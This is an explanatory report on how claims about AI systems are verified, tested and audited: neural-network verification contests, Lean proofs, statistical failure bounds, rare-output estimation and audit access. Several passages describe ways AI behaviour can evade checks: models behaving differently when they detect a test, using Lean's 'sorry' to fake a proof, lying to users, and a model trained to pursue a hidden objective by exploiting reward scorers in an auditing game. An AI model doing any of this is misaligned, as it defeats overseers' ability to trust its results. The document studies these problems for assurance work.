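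They describe all their certificates as sound, but the results for the whole model depend on an error term that they estimate by sampling and then double for safety. They searched 450 cases for counterexamples and found none, which supports the estimate but does not prove it. The permitted changes are also tiny. In the smaller model they used for calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 covered only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word with another.

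Changing the model can make a proof easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the part of GPT-2 that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. A solver then proves several properties of the new mechanism over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, including equivalence to a reference program. Anyone could also check that equivalence by running all 1,280 prompts. The proof is more useful for another property, robustness to continuous changes in the model's internal values, because there are infinitely many cases to check. These results do not apply to the original GPT-2.

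Compact proofs use an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof about how often it is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) introduced the approach using small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. If the model works by giving most attention to the largest number, a program can instead use the weights to bound how often this mechanism could fail.

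*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The result is a rate claim established by proof instead of sampling. The explanation need not be trusted, because a bad one should weaken the bound without making it false.

Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model allowed shorter proofs. Their models had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. They call the main obstacle to going further "compounding structureless errors". Some of a model's weights look like noise, with no usable pattern, so a proof has to allow for the largest error they could cause. These allowances add up until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that worst-case proofs may have to be replaced with estimates of what typically happens,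 which would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work.

### How a verified result can be wrong

Verification tools usually prove claims about exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are spaced two apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but if the computer subtracts first and adds 1 afterwards, the answer is 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders on different machines. A developer could build this calculation into a network and make the network misbehave only when the answer is 0, and a proof about exact arithmetic would miss this because it would treat the answer as always 1.

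In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit this kind of difference by detecting the order and precision of the calculations on the machine where they run. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They argue that bounding a network's exact output does not bound its output on real hardware, and that bounding the latter takes much more computation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to search for inputs that break a supposedly verified guarantee. It recommends modelling the rounding in the proof or using networks that calculate with whole numbers. If the developer is honest, rounding will probably matter only when a network is very close to violating its specification, but a customer who suspects the developer has more reason to worry, because the network could have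 been built to exploit rounding.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a specification's limits, so one tool could prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran the network on one fixed version of the software. If the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool got full marks, but the organisers did not use its answer to mark another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case could still change on another computer.

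The tools also have bugs. In the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 penalties, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94, and even α,β-CROWN received one.

The scoring can miss false proofs, because a tool that reports a specification as proved earns the points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox bases its "proofs" on samples of a network's outputs, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned points for 204 of them. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may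 therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the scoring did not confirm them.

Two benchmarks address this. One consists of 100 networks made from logic puzzles that the designers had already solved. The other contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark.

### Proofs that another program can check

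A tool that finds a violation can report the input, and anyone can run the network on it. A tool that claims there is no violation could similarly provide a proof for a separate program to check. For the small network above, the proof would contain the split and one calculation for each case:

- When x<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>2</sub>, y = 2x<sub>2</sub>. Doubling the inequality x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.
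- When x<sub>1</sub> < x<sub>2</sub>, y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. Adding x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0 and x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each formula for y follows from the network, and that the inequalities add up as claimed. This doesn't require any information about how the tool chose the split. The same method works for larger ReLU networks, where the proof is a tree of splits with a list of multipliers for the inequalities at the end of each branch. Isac and colleagues described a tool that produces such proofs in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. The main drawback is the size of the proofs, because a search through a million cases may produce a proof with a million branches.

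The checker can be far simpler than the tool, so people can examine it more carefully. Checking proofs also makes it less important how the tool was written. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 problems solved and no penalties, was written over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A customer who doubts such code could check the tool's proofs instead of trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would still apply only to exact arithmetic unless the checker also modelled the rounding.

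### Checking each output instead of the model

Proving properties of a large language model as a whole is currently impractical, but a customer may only need to know that a particular output is correct. If the output is a mathematical theorem or a computer program, the customer can ask the model to supply a proof with it, as self-proving models do.

Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs. Its kernel, a small program, checks finished proofs and accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same check whether an AI found the proof by guesswork or by trying millions of possibilities. It can accept a false theorem only if it has a bug or the axioms are inconsistent.

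The customer still has to check which axioms the proof uses. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which temporarily accepts the step as if it were an axiom. This is useful while writing a long proof, but a model could use it to make any statement appear proved. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". Rechecking the proof with the kernel in a separate, clean copy of Lean also guards against a submission that tampers with the software around the kernel.

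AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described by Hubert and colleagues (2026), produces proofs in Lean. It learned by attempting many formal problems and using Lean to check its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Nobody had to trust AlphaProof's reasoning, because Lean had checked every step. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Lean could not check whether the translations were faithful.

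Weaker checks can also be useful when a full proof is not available. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) describe software that extracts equations from a language model's working as it writes and compares the two sides of each equation numerically, using sampled values for any variables. When the sides differ, the software prompts the model to redo the step. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 62.4% to 68.0%. Numerical agreement is not a proof, and because the software checks each equation without looking at the original question, it would accept a correct calculation that answered the wrong question.

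### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The same problem arises with complete proofs. One of the Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved asks for all real numbers α for which a certain sum is always a multiple of n. In Lean, the solver might have to fill in the blank in "the set of all such α is ___" and prove the result. A useful answer is "the even integers". But a solver could write "the set of all such α", which makes the statement trivially true. The kernel would accept the proof, so somebody has to rule out such answers another way.

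Small details of a formal language can also change what a statement means. Suppose a company asks for a proof that its payments software never overdraws an account, and the model writes this in Lean as "balance − payment ≥ 0". If both amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces any negative result with 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is therefore true of any payment, even one larger than the balance. A correct version would say "payment ≤ balance". Someone who knows Lean would notice the mistake, but the company's finance director might not.

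The risk is greater when the model under test writes the statements to be proved. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) examines Safe, a system that uses Lean to check each step of a language model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements and decides which cases they cover. In one of Yin's experiments, a verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the language model had given it the wrong subproblems to check.

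Yin also points out that checking an answer does not show that it is complete. Substituting x = 2 into x<sup>2</sup> = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not show that −2 is another. A formal statement can require all the solutions, but only if its author remembers to specify this. Yin's paper is a single-author preprint with only small case studies, but this point does not depend on them.

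A person can usually read a statement much faster than its proof. Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state and well over a hundred pages to prove. A software specification, however, may be almost as long as the program, since it has to cover every exception that the company cares about. The company could test the specification by writing down ten payments that should be allowed and ten that should not, and checking whether it classifies them correctly. An example involving an overdraft would expose the mistake about natural numbers, but tests like these can still miss mistakes.

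Networks have the same problem when the property is about meaning. The sentence-classification benchmark in VNN-COMP includes a network that classifies whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier checks that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a violation there might never occur in practice. A real question they left out may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

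### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes to extend formal verification from a system's outputs to their effects on the world. The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that people can check, showing that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

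For the payments agent, the world model would describe the bank, the approvals file and what suppliers might send, and the specification would forbid unapproved payments. For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would contain equations for the flow of electricity, and the specification would require every line to stay within its limits. If the world model includes chance, the proof may also bound the probability of harm.

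VNN-COMP 2026 includes a very small example of all three parts. A neural network steers a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. A second network predicts the drone's motion, and a third assigns each state a number, rather like its energy. The combined system has 275 parameters and six inputs. If the number keeps falling, the drone settles into a stable position. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving that the number falls throughout 68 regions and finding counterexamples in the other 12. The second network, which serves as the world model, is trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs cover a real drone only as far as that approximation holds.

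Critics object that nobody has an adequate world model for many of the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that people cannot model things such as human biology in enough detail to guarantee what will happen. To prove that an AI-designed drug won't harm a patient, the verifier would need a model of the patient's body and accurate measurements of its current state. A model of how advice might affect an election would have to predict how millions of people would react.

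The specification poses a similar difficulty. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young recommends physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current whatever the software does. Such limits avoid the need to verify the AI, but somebody still has to know which ones would prevent the harm.

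Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as the world model, but argue that the model need not be exact. Engineers routinely design bridges and aircraft using simplified models with safety margins. A world model could likewise cover a range of possibilities where people are uncertain, so that the proof holds for all of them. If designers don't know the wind speed, they can prove that a drone remains stable in any wind up to 15 metres per second. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. AI systems could help write the models and specifications, which would reduce the work, although people would have to check what they wrote.

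I find this reply convincing for systems with a narrow job in a well-understood environment, but less so for a general-purpose assistant. A cautious model of how people respond to advice would allow for so many reactions that it would rule out almost every useful answer, while a less cautious one might omit the reaction that causes the harm. The backup system would also help little if the harm occurred before anyone noticed that the model was wrong.

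In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funding body, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In the competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems in a power grid benchmark, which covered limits on power flow, generation and voltage. The largest network in the benchmark has 680,000 parameters. The physics of power grids is unusually well understood, but the benchmark's designers note that even here, the changes they make to electricity demand do not exactly match physical laws.

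## What a clean test record proves

Current proof tools cannot handle most claims about large language models, so the evidence for these claims usually comes from tests. Suppose the payments agent handles 1,000 test invoices without making an unapproved payment. This result supports a claim about how often the agent makes unapproved payments, but it does not prove that the agent never makes one. The tester can calculate how strong the claim about frequency is, but the calculation relies on assumptions that often do not hold for AI systems.

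### The bound from zero failures

If the agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This probability equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

If a system passes all n independent tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For large n the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

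| Clean tests | Bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

The 95% means that a tester who always uses this formula will state a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.3% of the time. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the agent before the test.

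The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a clean record cannot show which. The one-in-a-million reused-number fault has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, so even that many clean tests barely help distinguish an agent with the fault from a faultless one. A single failure in 1,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

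Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is fewer than 10<sup>-9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

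Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10<sup>-9</sup> chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is 10<sup>10</sup> hours, which is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't avoid the problem, because the common bugs appear first and the rare ones remain. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in a command and control system, where it took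 nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer.

These numbers depend on how often people use the system and how quickly a tester can run it. Butler and Finelli found that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Popular language models are at the other extreme, since they answer billions of queries a day.

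IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Later writers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set one. The limit depends on how much testing someone can afford, and cheaper computers have raised it.

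### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if the assessor begins with no information and the software runs for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

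After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of 10<sup>9</sup> further hours without failure must first observe 10<sup>9</sup> such hours.

An assessor who has other evidence can start with a more favourable prior, but can rarely justify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only an 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit this statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies the method to the chance that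 software will handle its next m uses without failing.

For the payments agent, suppose the assessor has read the twenty lines of code in front of the bank and is 80% confident that unapproved payments are impossible. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most b. In the worst case, the other 20% of the probability lies just above b, where failures are hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is

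0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − b)<sup>n</sup>).

Confidence that the failure rate is below a limit b reaches 95% after about 1.56/b clean tests. The classical bound needs 3/b, so the prior roughly halves the testing. Even so, a limit of one in a billion still requires more than 1.5 billion clean tests. A stronger prior would reduce the number, and an assessor who was 95% confident at the start would need no tests, but the conclusion would then rest entirely on the reading of the code.

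Developers sometimes offer their track record as prior evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones met their targets. Testing could not have confirmed that they met a target of one failure in a billion.

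### When use differs from the test

The 3/n bound applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test and U(x) its probability in use. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, then U(x) ≤ cT(x) for every x. Adding this up over all the inputs on which the agent fails gives

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test.

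The bound therefore becomes 3c/n. If some kinds of invoice are twice as common in use as in the test, 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.6%. The correction can't be smaller without further information, because the failures may all be on the kinds that are more common in use.

Suppose that reused invoice numbers appeared on one in a million test invoices, but fraudsters have since learned about them and they now appear on one in 1,000 of the invoices the agent receives. Then c is 1,000, and 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 300%, which rules nothing out. If people can send the agent something that the test could never have included, c is infinite.

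Testers seldom know c. They can compare logs from testing and use, but only on features they thought to record. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Such predictions are harder for language models because users can type anything and share prompts that get past safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the settings tested.

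### Repeated tests, missed failures and updates

Test cases for language models are often variations on a few templates. Suppose a tester collects 100 invoices and asks a language model to write ten versions of each. If the agent always treats all ten versions of an invoice alike, the 1,000 tests contain only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3%.

A run's chance of failing can also depend on whether the previous run failed. For example, an agent that has misread a supplier's record may keep making the same mistake until someone corrects the record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this using the overall chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails directly after another failure, both of which are unknown. If the first is 0.3% and the second is 90%, failures come in clusters of about ten with long gaps between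 them, and the chance that 1,000 consecutive runs are all clean is about 74%. If failures were independent and occurred at the same overall rate, that chance would be 5%.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the scoring method misses 20% of failures at random, the bound from 1,000 apparently clean tests rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. If it misses every payment with a forged approval, no number of tests can give a bound on those payments. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that once computers can run enormous numbers of tests, doubts about the testing software and the scoring become the main limit. Scoring three billion answers at one minute each would take one person about 5,700 years without a break.

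Sometimes people know that failures occurred but not what type they were. In that case, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates the confidence for each possible combination of failure types and uses the lowest. If there are two failures and each could be either of two types, there are three combinations.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the agent fails on test 600 and the developer fixes the fault, only the 400 tests after the fix are tests of the new version. If they are all clean, they give an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. The first 599 can't be included because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable this could make the software. Retraining a language model is an especially uncertain fix because it can change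 answers unrelated to the fault. Even without an update, an agent that stores memories may become more or less reliable over time. Butler and Finelli note that such a system needs more testing than a stable one because the tester has to estimate its failure rate at each stage.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will probably pass a single test. But the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%, and users of a popular model may send that request thousands of times.

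The forecast uses the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. According to statistical theory, the extreme values in many kinds of large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the transformed probabilities. The logarithm of the highest probability then shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

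Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>-6</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>-4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third for the worst query in 10,000, giving a probability of about 1 in 460, and by another third for the worst in 100,000, giving about 1 in 60.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured a query's risk as the probability that it would produce one specific harmful answer. The models tested were 2024 versions of Claude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7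 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a keyword for the substance. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. A keyword is only a rough sign that an answer is useful to an attacker.

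Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and their experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. They also provide no error bars, so a forecast is not a bound like 3/n. More fundamentally, the method can forecast only failures that already have some small probability on the tested queries. If the payments agent always fails on a reused number and never fails otherwise, every invoice in a clean test will have an elicitation probability of zero, and the method will have nothing to extrapolate from.

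### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

A tester can look for rare failures more efficiently through importance sampling, which means making the failures more common in the test and then correcting for the change. If a reused number is 1,000 times as likely in the test as in real use, the tester counts each resulting failure as one thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples its answers to a query, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. It reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure that rare.

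*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that does not need to find any failures. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of text to small transformers and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text, but they allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

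The alternative method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. This works well if the two parts are independent, but in a real model they may not be. Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling was usually the better of the two.

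Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and found weaknesses in both. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had removed the zeros by adjusting their estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

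Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It estimates how often the activations come fairly close to producing the output, then how often those come closer still, and multiplies the results. If six stages each have a one in ten chance, the estimate is one in a million. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

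In both comparisons, the models had at most four layers, the text was random and the "failure" was a single word fragment. Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain, because an output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The activations their method examines may not correspond to any text a user could type.

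### Searching for the worst case

Red-teamers try to make a system fail, choosing each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. If a red-teamer gets the payments agent to make an unapproved payment on the 200th attempt, this proves that such a failure is possible. It does not show that the agent fails once in 200 uses, because ordinary suppliers don't write invoices the way a red-teamer does. The failure rate in use could be one in a billion, or could become very high once the trick is public.

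An unsuccessful search for failures doesn't establish a failure rate either. The upper bound of 3/n doesn't apply to 200 failed attacks unless the red-teamer drew them at random from a distribution that also describes real use. Importance sampling can turn the results of a search into a rate, but the tester must know how likely each input was in the search and is in real use, and red-teamers who improvise know neither probability. Wu and Hilton observe that importance sampling also tends to fail when failing inputs are hard to find, which is when an estimate would be most useful.

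A planned search still leaves gaps. For the one-parameter classifiers described earlier, Agarwal shows that n test inputs between 0 and 1 must leave an untested stretch at least 1/(n + 1) long.

Whether a bound on the failure rate or a determined search for failures matters more depends on the harm. A company that can reverse mistaken payments mainly needs to know how many there will be, so the bound is useful. If one failure could be catastrophic, or an attacker could repeat it at will, a low average rate offers little reassurance and the search is more informative.

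### What a test report must disclose

Developers usually publish evaluation results in a document called a system card, but NPR reports that these can contain little detail about how the developer obtained them. The evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, includes questions about the conditions of the evaluation and conflicts of interest. Readers can't calculate or interpret a bound on the failure rate unless the report states:

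- The number of tests and failures, including any results that the tester discarded and the reasons for discarding them.
- The rule for stopping. A tester who keeps going until the record looks good enough has not run a test of fixed length.
- The source of the inputs, how the tester selected them, and how they differ from expected use. If the tester has an estimate of c, the report should give it and explain where it came from.
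- How many tests were independent, and how many were variations on the same case.
- The definition of failure, the scoring method, and the share of known failures that the method missed.
- The exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and settings, and any changes during the test.
- The confidence level and the expected number of uses, so that readers can convert the bound into a number of failures.
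- Every other test of the same claim, including those that the developer chose not to publish.

Whether the developer reports every batch of tests can matter as much as the number of tests. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a batch. If the developer runs 20 such batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 64%, and a report on that batch alone would look the same as an honest report.

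## What auditors can see, and whether they tested the deployed system

Two auditors can run the same 1,000 test invoices through a payments agent and justify different conclusions if one of them can also read the agent's logs, weights or source code. Both conclusions apply only to the version they tested. The company may give its customers a different version, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently in normal use.

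### Four kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines grey-box access as access to a deployed system's records, such as its logs, its instructions and the actions it took through other software, but not to the model's internals. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Owotogbe and colleagues add outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Interviews with staff also belong in this category. The boundaries vary between papers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, for example, count training data as white-box.

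| Access | A claim about the payments agent that it can support | A claim that it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent paid this invoice without an approval, or does so rarely on a stated mix of invoices. | The agent failed because it matched the invoice to last year's approval. |
| Grey-box | The logs show that the agent looked up last year's approval just before it paid. | The agent learned to do this from faulty training data. |
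| White-box | A particular part of the model responds to the invoice number and ignores the date. | Two engineers reviewed every change. |
| Outside-the-box | Two engineers signed off every recorded change, and every route to the bank runs through the approval check. | The model handles untested invoices well. |

Different people often hold different kinds of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an investment firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the logs and can replay the conversations, so it might find a corrupted document the assistant had retrieved. The firm cannot tell whether someone poisoned the model's training data, but the model's supplier can. A regulator with only inputs and outputs may have to build a substitute model that behaves similarly and experiment on that, which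 gives a less certain answer. Real access is also patchier than the four labels suggest. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the instructions.

According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a developer's own teams usually have white-box access, trusted outside auditors usually have grey-box access, and regulators may have either. Independent researchers and ordinary users usually have only black-box access. However, users see how the system behaves in real use, so they may find failures that never occurred in the developer's controlled tests.

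### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who sees only outputs has to look for failures by trial and error. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from a filter in front of it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, and can briefly retrain the model to check for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Documents and code can help the auditor decide where to look.

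These are reasons to think more access helps, but they don't establish how much access a particular claim requires. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied the probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could use. Comparing every combination shows whether one resource can replace another. If 1,000 queries without access to the model's internals worked as well as 100 queries with it, a developer that wanted to protect its trade secrets could offer the extra queries instead.

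Goyal and colleagues' first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of discrimination. They trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Seeing the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has nearly all the relevant information. The rate claim about the payments agent is similar in this respect.

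In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised it by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05, so even full access gave an average of only about 0.7. A developer could in principle fake the internals too, though Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing an answer.

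The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts but no internals, the average AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer of internals it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it was 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing. But these probes were tested on the same types of lies they had learned from. On other types, the average for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type the score was close to chance, and more training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Auditors are likely to face this harder case, since nobody can supply labelled examples of a kind of lie they haven't discovered.

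The method needs a laboratory where researchers already know the right answers and have full access, so an auditor can't use it during a real audit. A better probe might do more with the same resources. But the plots comparing combinations of resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which run to pick. The results are most useful for designing audits. They suggest regulators should decide on access separately for each claim, including when choosing between a few evaluators embedded in a company and many outsiders with less access.

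### Looking for planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault, and a team of auditors has to find it without being told what it is. Since the organisers know what the fault is, they can measure how well the auditors did.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the systems that score models during training. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered the objective, while a fourth team that could only query the model did not. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team lacked that access. Because the other three had both the weights and the training data, the game doesn't show which made the difference.

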